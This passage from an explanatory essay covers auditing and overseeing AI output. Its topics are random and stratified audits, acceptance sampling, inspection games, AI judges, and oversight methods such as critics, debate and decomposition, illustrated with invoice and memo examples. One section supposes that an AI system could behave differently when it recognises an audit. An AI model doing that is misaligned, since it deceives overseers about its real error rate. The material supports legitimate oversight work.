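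The airport study shows that planted images can measure attention. It doesn't show that they increase it, because every officer saw them. Better evidence comes from experiments that varied how often threats appeared. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which security officers searched five sets of X-rays, with threats common only in the fourth. They caught more threats in that set, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* reports that people watching simulated security cameras missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, and 25% when threats came more often.

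These results support planting errors, but not necessarily paying reviewers to find them, because frequent threats alone may have been enough to keep reviewers looking. Yin and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether payment helps either. The researchers simulated reviewers who responded to bonuses as the model predicts, so the results can't show whether real people would.

Planting test items also achieves little if nobody uses the results. In 2016 the US congressional watchdog GAO found that American airports had not sent all their results to a national database, although the rules required it, partly because of incompatible software. Officials told GAO that they didn't systematically analyse test results for national trends that could guide training. At about the same time, undercover teams got weapons or explosive materials past American security in 95% of attempts, according to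 a Good Morning America report two years later. Those teams tested whole checkpoints, so the X-ray operators may have been responsible for only some of the failures.

### Reasons other than pay

The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients caught about a third of the errors without a bonus for each one. Reviewers on a fixed wage would never look if money were their only motive, but they may also care about the patient, fear blame or take pride in their work. The clerk whose embarrassment would be equivalent to losing $20 already has some reason to look.

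These motives can weaken as AI improves, just as financial ones do. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI advice. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the advice blindly and didn't improve with practice, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and improved their skills. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people likewise put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

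Feedback may help keep reviewers interested. Airport officers almost never see a real bomb, so without planted images they would rarely learn how well they detect bombs. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that this feedback motivates officers, and that more realistic images would motivate them more. The office could tell its clerk immediately when she catches or misses a planted error, even if it pays no bonus.

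Giving reviewers some control over their work may help too. In a four-month trial that Buser describes, 22 officers could read X-rays for up to an hour and stop whenever they felt tired, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The first group stopped after about 35 minutes on average and reported being more engaged, though that may be because they enjoyed being part of an experiment. The share of planted images they caught fell during a session only when they worked through bags quickly. An office that lets its clerk decide when to take a break but expects her to clear more invoices per hour could lose the benefit.

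## What random audits can and cannot show

Checking can catch errors before they do harm, and it can show how often the AI is wrong. A set of cases chosen to catch errors is usually bad for estimating the error rate.

Suppose the clerk checks only the 80 handwritten invoices each week, and the office pays the 720 typed ones unread. This made sense when 0.5% of the typed invoices were wrong. Then the vendor updates the AI model, and the error rate for typed invoices rises to 3%. The number of wrong typed invoices goes from about four a week to about 22, but the clerk's records look the same because she never sees a typed invoice. Nobody in the office knows that checking them all would now save $5,400 a week, after the cost of the checks.

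*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the range of error rates that such records allow by themselves. If the clerk finds 12 errors in 80 invoices and doesn't look at the other 720, the error rate for all 800 could be anywhere between 1.5% and 91.5%. Nobody would believe the higher figure, but the reasons for doubting it have to come from outside her records. An office that checks only answers below a confidence threshold has the same problem with the answers above it.

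The remedy is to check a random sample of the accepted invoices. Checking 30 typed invoices a week costs $90 and, at the old error rate, prevents about $52 in losses, so the net cost is less than $40 a week. If the error rate has risen to 3% and the clerk catches 70% of errors, she has a 47% chance of finding at least one in the first week and 72% within two. At the old rate she would still find one in about 10% of weeks, so one error doesn't prove that the rate has changed, but it is a good reason to check another hundred invoices.

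A sample of difficult cases can also make a system look worse than it is. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied software that flags AI replies containing unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. For one type of prompt, a second AI model used as the reference agreed with 67% of the flags in a sample rich in difficult replies, but with 96% in a representative sample. The 96% figure is based on only 24 flagged replies, but it is the better estimate of how the software performs on ordinary replies. The difficult sample is more useful for finding out how the software fails.

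### Three hundred clean checks

If a share p of the accepted invoices is wrong, the chance of checking n of them at random and finding no errors is about (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that is 4.9%. So if the office checks 300 invoices at random and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n checks with no errors is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

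| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Cost at $3 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $900 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $9,000 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | $90,000 |

A single error among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Random audits therefore measure common errors well but are nearly useless for rare, serious ones. The office's agent made a serious mistake in one of every 5,000 deletions from the production database. To show that the rate was no higher than that, the office would need 15,000 deletions in a row without such a mistake. At 100 deletions a year, this would take 150 years, and the office would probably have replaced the agent by then.

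The rule of three also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which advises medical researchers on studying treatment harms, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before concluding anything from a study that found none. If the auditor catches only a share d of errors, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). For a clerk who catches 70% of errors, 300 checks that find none rule out error rates above 1.4%. If she caught only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the same result would rule out only rates above 7.4%.

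False alarms, by contrast, raise the measured error rate. If 2% of invoices are wrong, and the clerk catches 70% of those but also marks 5% of the correct ones as wrong, she will report an error rate of 6.3%. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for both missed errors and false alarms, but someone first has to measure how often she makes each kind of mistake.

A simpler option is to make the audit more careful than the office's usual checks. For 30 invoices a week, the clerk and a colleague can each enter the amount without seeing the AI's entry. Doing this for 800 invoices would take a lot of staff time, but an audit needs only a small number of reliable answers.

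### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Factories use random samples to decide whether to accept a delivered batch. An *acceptance-sampling plan* sets how many items to inspect and how many bad ones to allow. NIST stresses that the plan's purpose is to make this decision, not to estimate the quality of the batch.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan in which the buyer inspects 52 items and accepts the batch if no more than three are bad. If a share p of a large batch is bad, the chance of finding exactly k bad items is

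C(52, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵²⁻ᵏ

where C(52, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 52. Adding up the results for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives the chance that the buyer accepts the batch. The plan's *operating characteristic curve* plots this chance against the share of bad items.

| Share of the batch that is bad | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 73.9% |
| 7% | 50.2% |
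| 10% | 22.3% |
| 12% | 11.5% |

This plan would be far too lenient for the office's invoices. Checking them is worth the cost if more than 0.86% are wrong, but a batch with 5% wrong would pass three times out of four.

Allowing fewer bad items in the sample catches more bad batches but also rejects more good ones. CQE Academy, a training site for quality engineers, calculates that a batch with 5% bad items has a 54% chance of passing if the buyer inspects 50 items and allows two bad ones, but only an 8% chance if the buyer allows none. The stricter plan would also reject about 40% of batches with only 1% bad items. To reject most bad batches without rejecting so many good ones, the buyer has to inspect more items.

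W. Edwards Deming, whose rule was to inspect everything or nothing, disliked acceptance sampling. Baudin quotes his complaint that it guarantees "some customers will get defective products". When a batch with 5% defective items passes, nearly all of those items remain in it, because the inspector has removed only the few found in the sample.

Sampling can't sort batches by quality if every invoice has the same independent chance of being wrong. Some batches will pass the test and others will fail, but on average the unsampled invoices in both groups will have the same error rate. Sampling helps only if error rates differ between batches, as with the 50 invoices in a new layout.

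The objection is weaker if failing a batch leads to a full inspection. NIST calculates the result for batches of 10,000 items, assuming that inspectors replace every bad item they find in a rejected batch. The worst case is when 6% of incoming items are bad, which leaves an average of 3.7% of outgoing items bad. If 10% of incoming items are bad, only 2.2% of outgoing ones are, because most batches fail and inspectors replace the bad items in them. At that rate, they inspect an average of nearly 7,800 items per batch, compared with 70 when 1% of incoming items are bad.

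### Checking some groups more than others

A random audit doesn't have to give every invoice the same chance of selection. The office can divide the invoices into groups, sample some groups more heavily, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*.

Suppose the office handles 3,200 invoices in four weeks, 90% of them typed. It audits 200 typed ones and finds one error (0.5%), then audits 100 handwritten ones and finds 15 (15%). Dividing 16 errors by 300 checks would give an error rate of 5.3%, which is much too high, because a third of the audited invoices were handwritten. The correct estimate is

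90% × 0.5% + 10% × 15% = 1.95%

If the true rates are 0.5% and 15.5%, the standard error of this estimate (how far it typically is from the truth) is about 0.58 percentage points. To get the same precision by sampling all the invoices at the same rate, the office would have to check about 590 invoices instead of 300.

For the most precise estimate, the number of checks in a group should be proportional to the group's size multiplied by √(p × (1 − p)), where p is its error rate. Groups get more checks if they are larger or if their error rate is closer to 50%. An office that cares more about money than the number of errors can measure the variation in dollars instead, which shifts checks towards large invoices. Every group should get some checks, however reliable it seems, because otherwise the office would have to guess its error rate.

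Auditors can group answers by the AI's own confidence even if that confidence is badly calibrated, because the estimate relies on random draws within each group rather than on accurate confidence scores. Choi and colleagues simulated this with answers from OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 to multiple-choice exam questions, 80.5% of which were right. Dividing 200 checks among the confidence groups in proportion to their size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Dividing the checks equally gave a typical error of 4.6 points, because the model was highly confident about most questions and an equal split put too many checks into the small groups.

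The usual formula gives a typical error of about 2.8 points for a plain random sample of 200. Grouping by confidence therefore reduced the error only a little here, and dividing the checks badly among the groups increased it much more than not grouping at all.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

With ordinary statistical tests, it is a mistake for an auditor to stop and raise the alarm after finding three errors in the first ten invoices, unless she planned for the possibility of stopping early. A test's 5% chance of a false alarm holds only if she looks at the result once. If she looks after every invoice and is willing to continue indefinitely, she is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

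Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use tests that remain valid however often the auditor looks. They work like a series of fair bets. Suppose the vendor claims that no more than 2% of invoices are wrong, and the auditor bets an imaginary dollar against this. Each randomly chosen invoice multiplies her money by 5 if it is wrong and by about 0.918 if it is right. (These multipliers come from comparing an error rate of 10% with one of 2%: 10 ÷ 2 and 90 ÷ 98.) If exactly 2% are wrong, the average multiplier is

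0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1

so she can't expect to make money. Her chance of ever having $20 is then at most one in 20, no matter how long she plays. If she does reach $20, she can stop at once and reject the vendor's claim with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. This happens if she finds a third error by the 24th invoice, for example, or a fourth by the 44th.

Zhou and colleagues use more refined bets to test whether the AI does badly on any sizeable group of cases. The auditor can choose each case after seeing all the earlier results, so she can follow up on her suspicions. This means she can't also estimate the average error rate.

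An automated auditor was tested on an AI system that reads clinical notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing or use drugs. Experts had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 answers. The system agreed with them on 88%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category and was below the required 83% in 11 categories. The auditor started with 20 random answers and retrained a small model after each new one to predict where the system would fail. It came to concentrate on the weak categories without having been given a list of them. With the best of the tests tried, it found the problem more often and with fewer labels than the methods that fixed their sampling in advance, except for one that was designed using knowledge of the weak categories.

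Passing such an audit means less than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably declare a pass before the auditor has used up a budget set in advance, because she might still find a problem on the next try. Even then, a pass shows only that the auditor's search did not find a weak group. In their simulations, auditors with poor search methods often passed systems that had such a group.

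### Letting an AI judge do most of the counting

The office could also have a second AI system judge every invoice, then use a few human labels to correct for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge flags a share g of all invoices. If it catches a share d of the wrong ones and wrongly flags a share f of the correct ones, the true error rate is

p = (g − f) ÷ (d − f)

If 2% of invoices are wrong, a judge that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 3.5% of the correct invoices will flag about 5% of all invoices.

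People have to measure d and f, and small mistakes in f matter a lot when errors are rare. In this example, misjudging f by one percentage point moves the estimate of p by about 1.3 points, when p is only 2%. Having the AI judge more invoices, even a million, would not reduce this uncertainty.

Choi and colleagues work out when a judge saves money compared with a plain random audit by people. If an AI judgement costs a fraction m of what a human label costs, the condition is

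(√A + √(m × D))² < p × (1 − p)

where

A = [p × √(d(1 − d)) + (1 − p) × √(f(1 − f))]² ÷ (d − f)²

D = g(1 − g) ÷ (d − f)²

A reflects the uncertainty from measuring the judge's mistakes, and D reflects the uncertainty from applying the judge to only a sample of invoices. Even if AI judgements are free, the judge saves human labels only if A is smaller than p × (1 − p). In the example, A is 0.060 and p × (1 − p) is 0.0196, so the office would need about three times as many human labels with the AI judge as without it. The judge would save labels only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1.1% of correct invoices.

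Choi and colleagues then had eight AI models judge one another's answers to exam questions, making 56 pairs. The judge would have saved human labels in six pairs on text questions and in none on questions with images. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. When most answers are right, a judge can be accurate overall by accepting nearly everything, including most of the wrong answers.

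The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the judge saved money if a human label cost more than about 9 cents. In the other five pairs where a judge could help, that threshold ranged from about 34 cents to $21.55. Stronger judges should do better, but the comparison favors the judges because Choi and colleagues don't count the cost of finding the wrong answers needed to measure d. At a 2% error rate, the office would have to check about 2,500 invoices to find 50 wrong ones.

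*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible method for deciding between two possible error rates as cheaply as possible. For each item, the auditor can ask the AI, ask a person, or ask the AI first and then a person if the AI's answer leaves enough doubt. She stops once the evidence is strong enough. In a numerical example, this cost up to 39% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The savings were largest when human labels were neither very cheap nor very expensive.

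Ham and colleagues' main result assumes that the auditor already knows how often the AI judge makes each kind of mistake. They also show how to estimate these rates from a trial in which people and the AI label the same items, but the trial costs money. An office that audits the same kind of invoice every month can spread that cost over many audits, until someone changes the judge or the system it judges.

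### When the inspected party responds

The possibility of an audit may well change what an office worker does, but it doesn't change the accuracy of an existing invoice.

Suppose the office pays an outside reviewer $400 to check the sources in each research memo. She can save herself $200 of work by skipping the sources and reporting that everything is fine. If the office audits a memo by repeating some of her work, it has an 80% chance of discovering that she skipped them. She then has to do the work after all and loses future business worth $1,000 to her.

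Let a be the probability of an audit. If she skips the work, she keeps the $200 with probability 1 − 0.8a and loses $1,000 with probability 0.8a, so her expected gain is $200 − $960a. This is negative if a is above 20.8%. In general, if cheating gains G, an audit reveals it with probability d, and the penalty is F, cheating stops paying when

a > G ÷ (d × (G + F))

If the penalty were $5,000, auditing 4.8% of the memos would be enough. If audits revealed only 40% of skipped work, the office would need to audit almost 42%. And if they revealed less than a sixth of it, auditing every memo wouldn't deter her.

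The formula works only if she can't predict which memos the office will audit. If the office audits every fourth memo in order, she can do those properly and skip the work on the rest, even though the average audit rate, 25%, is above the threshold. The office should therefore choose memos at random after she has handed them in. It also can't exempt any kind of memo, such as short ones, because their audit probability would be zero.

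Game theorists call this situation an *inspection game*. The office is also tempted to cheat, by skipping audits. Say an audit costs $100 and discovering skipped work is worth $500 to the office. An audit is then worth its cost only if there is more than a 25% chance that she skipped the work, since 0.8 × 25% × $500 = $100. If she is always honest, the office saves money by giving up audits, but then she has no reason to be honest.

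If the office decides case by case, the only stable outcome is that it audits 20.8% of the memos and she skips the work on 25% of them. If the penalty is raised to $5,000, the office audits only 4.8% of the memos, and she still skips the work on 25%.

The office does much better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance. If it announces that it will audit 21% of the memos and does so, honest work is her best choice every time, and the office spends about the same on audits. The audits will then find nothing month after month, and sooner or later someone will propose cutting them as a waste of money. That would be a mistake, because without the audits honest work would no longer be her best choice.

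More inspection can serve as a penalty for poor work. In a 1942 remark quoted by NIST, Harold Dodge described a system that inspected good producers less and bad ones more, partly to encourage producers to control their own quality. The American standard for this kind of sampling includes rules for switching between normal, reduced and heightened inspection, though CQE Academy complains that many people leave them out. An office could likewise audit a reviewer with a good record less often, but still often enough to deter them from skipping the work.

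### Which parts apply to AI

If the office draws its sample at random from finished work, the sample represents all of that work, whether people or AI systems produced it and whatever their motives. Choosing the sample afterwards also helps if an AI system would behave differently when it saw signs of an audit. An audit that such a system could recognise would measure only its behaviour under audit.

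Deterrence is harder to transfer to AI systems. The reviewer does the work because she expects to lose business if she doesn't, but an AI system has no obvious equivalent. A developer can use audit results to retrain a model, but this changes the model directly rather than through fear of a penalty. Retraining also discourages only the faults that auditors recognise, so a low detection rate leaves many faults in place even after retraining.

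An AI system may still respond to what people tell it about the odds. Lijo's AI reviewer looked up fewer figures when its instructions gave a low error rate. But that experiment involved no audits or penalties, so it would be unwise to rely on an audit rate calculated from the formula to keep an AI system honest.

The formula does apply to the people and companies around the system. A vendor that reports its own error rates, a contractor that promises human review and an employee who certifies that she has read the AI's work can all save effort by doing less than they claim, and all have something to lose if the office finds out.

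If the office used 20 people as outside reviewers, an error by one would reveal little about the others. But every copy of an AI model has the same faults, so one error found in an audit may reveal a problem in thousands of other cases. Since a model update can suddenly change those faults, the office should audit more invoices in the first days after an update, then return to 30 a week.

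## Using AI to help with or replace the human check

Having a reviewer check a research memo costs $400 and catches 30% of the errors. The check would pay for itself if it cost less than $300 or caught more than 40%. Scalable oversight methods are meant to lower the cost or catch more errors by giving the reviewer an AI assistant, and some let AI do the whole check. The computing usually costs little, but the reviewer has to read what the assistant writes, and she may stop looking for errors it doesn't mention.

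### A critic that lists suspected faults

The simplest way to help the reviewer is to have a second AI system read the memo and list suspected errors. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc recount in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). The reviewer still has to judge whether each suspected error is real and look for errors that aren't on the list.

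*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested how much such critics catch by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made subtler ones, partly by deleting important sentences. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then reviewed the papers, as did two commercial review tools. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
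|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

All the systems together caught 93. Another AI model decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions, so small differences between systems mean little.

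The best critic cost 30 cents a paper, but it wrote about 51 comments on each one and caught about seven planted errors. Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments pointed to real faults in the original papers. If a reviewer needs three minutes to judge each comment, 51 comments take her more than two and a half hours. That may still be worthwhile for a research memo, whose sources can take days to follow up, but not for a short one that she could check in an hour.

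Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and had AI systems review both the altered papers and clean copies. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. The best system in astrophysics caught 71% of the planted errors, and a different system caught 81% in machine learning. As in the previous test, AI models did most of the scoring.

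The choice of model mattered most, but tools helped when they supplied evidence the model lacked. On the astrophysics papers, Claude caught 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could run code. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in those papers, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such lead on the machine learning papers, perhaps because the models' training had covered that literature better. An office that wants AI to check its memos should therefore give it access to the sources.

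### Errors that leave nothing to point at

The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted from a paper the details of the study's advance registration and the statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

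Fox and colleagues studied this weakness in AI judges that compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. They took accurate notes and made flawed copies, 293 with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy a lower score than the original, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%. Eight versions of the judge scored 79% to 94% on additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% on omissions.

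In practice, a judge has only one note to assess, with no perfect copy to compare it with. The best version with a tolerable false-alarm rate flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy:

- telling the judge to look for missing information as well as false information
- asking for a score instead of a yes or no
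- asking eight times and combining the answers
- rewording the instructions
- letting a program search for better instructions

None of these attempts produced a usable detector, and some made the judge more likely to flag any text. In a separate test on medical texts that contained wrong statements but no omissions, an instruction to check for completeness raised detection from 88% to 97%, but it also raised false alarms from 53% to 73%.

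The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note. When it did this in separate steps, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. With a single long instruction to do the same thing, it flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. Fox and colleagues suggest that "does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" gives a model something to examine, which "is anything missing?" does not.

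Both versions still missed most omissions, and both failed when the note repeated the deleted fact somewhere else. The procedure also needs a source that contains the missing fact. The office could use the procedure to check a summary against a meeting transcript, but it would not catch a competitor missing from a research memo if none of the memo's sources mentioned that competitor.

### Splitting a claim into smaller checks

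Checking facts one by one is an example of *decomposition*, which replaces one hard judgement with many easy ones. In AI safety research the idea goes back at least to 2018, when Christiano and colleagues proposed *iterated amplification*, a way to train a model on hard questions by combining answers to easier ones.

Zhang and colleagues work out when a person can rely on such checks. An AI system claims, for example, that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The reviewer picks a part to check, the AI supplies the details, and she checks them herself. She rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI answers.

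Suppose each check has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, and the reviewer mistakenly fails a true one 2% of the time. If the checks are independent, the results are:

| Checks required | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |

Each additional check halves the number of false claims that get through, but gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true one by mistake. She may also make more mistakes as she tires.

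Some claims don't split this well. If a schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them, checking one requirement at random has only a 5% chance of finding the problem. She would need 59 such checks to get the chance of missing it below 5%, so checking all 20 would be less work. Random checks save work when a false claim causes errors in many places, as when a memo relies on one bad source throughout.

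The person has to judge each part, and someone has to judge whether the parts add up to the claim. This can be difficult. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested their own approach only with AI systems as reviewers, so nobody yet knows how well people would do with it.

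### Two models arguing before a person

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the person doesn't have to find them herself. But she still has to recognise which objections are sound, and a fluent bad objection may look much like a good one.

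Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with the help of either debate or consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by 10% overall compared with consultancy. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 4.7% for sceptics.

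*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded the judges' beliefs beforehand, so that answers they already knew would not be credited to the debate. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The judges who saw debates had started ten points lower and had more room to improve, so the final gap of about nine points between the two groups may be a fairer measure of the benefit than the gain of 16. Even after a debate, the judges were right only 58% of the time, which would make them a poor check on AI output.

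Other results are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people who had structured help from AI did no better overall than the comparison groups. The paper points out that debate had beaten consultancy in experiments where the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, whereas its own comparison was with a capable model that was usually right. As of July 2025, its researchers knew of no public test in which structured help of this kind had led human judges to do better than simply consulting a modern frontier model.

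These findings fit together if debate mainly protects people from bad advice. When the adviser is nearly always right, most people do well to believe it, and a debate gives them a reason to doubt correct answers. Experiments that make the adviser wrong half the time come closer to measuring the detection rate. The office would want to know how often its reviewer rejects wrong memos after a debate, and how often she rejects good ones.

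Debate may also become less useful as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill between the overseer and the AI, but the success rate of every method fell as the AI got stronger.

### Judging which proposal is better

A checker can compare a figure in a memo with the correct one, but has no correct answer to compare with a recommendation to enter a new market. The closest test of whether AI can judge this kind of work comes from AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score research proposals that Claude had written, then tested whether AI models preferred the proposals the researchers had scored higher.

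Before the researchers discussed the proposals, one researcher's preferences matched another's only about 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then kept only preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. On the remaining 92 pairs, they estimated human agreement at 77%.

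The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and almost all the scores were consistent with guessing. These included the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general agent tasks. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals written for different research questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

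A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More fundamentally, *TASTE* uses the researchers' preferences as the right answers. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better research, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could in principle be right.

Still, an organisation that replaced its expert reviewers with one of these models would get very different decisions, with no evidence that they were better. An AI critic can check the figures in the office's strategy memos while the managers decide whether the advice is good.

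### A cheap check before an expensive one

Invoices are better suited to having AI do most of the checking. Suppose an AI checker costs 5 cents per invoice and passes 10% of the invoices to the clerk, including 80% of the wrong ones. In a week with 800 invoices, 16 of them wrong, the AI checks cost $40 and the clerk's 80 checks cost $240. She sees about 13 of the wrong invoices and catches 70% of those, or about nine, which saves $4,480. The net saving is $4,200, compared with $3,200 if she checks every invoice.

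The share of errors caught falls from 70% to 56%, because an error is caught only if both the AI and the clerk notice it. The office accepts this because the clerk's time costs so much more. For contract clauses, where an error costs 40 times as much, it might prefer a smaller drop.

Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, describe a system in which a cheap AI checker scores each answer. The system accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to an expensive check, which could be a person. As an audit, it also sends a few randomly chosen answers that it would otherwise have accepted or rejected. It uses the results of the expensive checks to adjust the two thresholds as it works and to choose among several cheap checkers. In tests on mathematics, logic and factual questions, the system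 was more accurate and cost less than relying on either of two cheap checkers alone.

The method assumes that the human check is always right, but the office's clerk sometimes makes mistakes. If she misses the same plausible-looking errors as the AI checker, the records will make the thresholds look safer than they are.

The check that uses more resources can also be another AI process. In *BudgetVerify* (Jenq and Shen, 2026), six models answered questions about companies' financial reports. For each answer, a small program chose whether the system would accept it, look it over for obvious slips, or solve the question from scratch and compare the results. The program used clues such as the kind of calculation and the model's stated confidence.

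Choosing in this way was nearly as accurate as always solving the question afresh, and it cost less. In some settings it was at least as accurate, possibly because the strongest check sometimes changes correct answers. No person judged the individual cases, but the program had learned from more than 6,000 questions with known answers. An office without such a collection would have to make one and have people check its answers.

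### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each catch 80% of errors, and an alarm from either one is enough to stop an output. If their misses are independent, together they miss 20% × 20%, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16 × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 12%.

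An unchecked contract clause costs the office an average of $800 in errors. A first checker that catches 80% of them reduces that to $160. A second checker with the same catch rate saves another $128 if its misses are independent of the first's, $64 if the correlation is 0.5, and nothing if it misses all the same errors. A second AI reading that costs a dollar is worth buying unless it misses almost all the same errors. A second lawyer at $150 isn't worth it even if her misses are independent.

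Critics of using AI to check AI argue that it gives false confidence, because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, as Catalini and colleagues also assume. Litvak's results partly support this. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a repeat reading by that model was worth nothing. (Different settings might have made the readings more varied.)

Different systems overlapped much less. The best one missed 29 of the 100 errors, but the others caught 22 of those, leaving seven that every system missed. Multiplying the miss rates of the 11 ranked systems, as if they were independent, would have predicted that about one error in 6,500 would escape them all, but the real figure was about one in 14. Adding AI checkers does catch more errors, but this usual calculation can underestimate the share they all miss by a factor of several hundred.

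The errors in Litvak's study came from neither the papers' authors nor the models reviewing them, and a model may be worse at detecting its own mistakes. But in Jenq and Shen's experiment, the same model wrote and checked each answer, and checking still corrected some errors. Jenq and Shen also cite evidence that checkers have more trouble detecting errors made by strong models than those made by weak ones.

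People also tend to miss the same problems that AI misses. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. They would have raised it to 90.5% if their misses had been independent of the classifier's.

A human reviewer may add more where AI checkers share a weakness, as they do with omissions. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies caught omissions about as well as they caught other errors. In Litvak's test, every AI system missed the same seven errors. A reviewer who caught a third of those would find two or three.

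She might not look for them, however, if the AI has already reported that the document is fine. Suppose the lawyer normally catches 50% of errors, but only 10% after a clean report from an AI critic. If the critic catches 80% of wrong figures, the two together miss only 18% of them, compared with the 50% she would miss alone. But if the critic can't detect missing clauses, the share that go unnoticed rises from 50% to 90%. The same critic can therefore reduce one kind of error in the office's contracts and increase another. To find out whether this is happening, the office would have to plant both kinds of error and give some of the contracts to the lawyer without the critic's report.

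## Tests of complete routing schemes

A routing scheme with a good confidence score and a careful reviewer can still do worse than a simpler scheme. To compare schemes, the office has to look at the final result, which reflects the mistakes of both the AI and the people.

Take the 800 weekly invoices again, 80 of them handwritten, and a clerk who catches 70% of errors.

| Scheme | Cost of checking | Errors that get through | Total weekly cost |
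|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | 16 | $8,000 |
| Check 80 at random | $240 | 14.9 | $7,680 |
| Check all 800 | $2,400 | 4.8 | $4,800 |
| Check the 80 handwritten ones | $240 | 7.3 | $3,900 |

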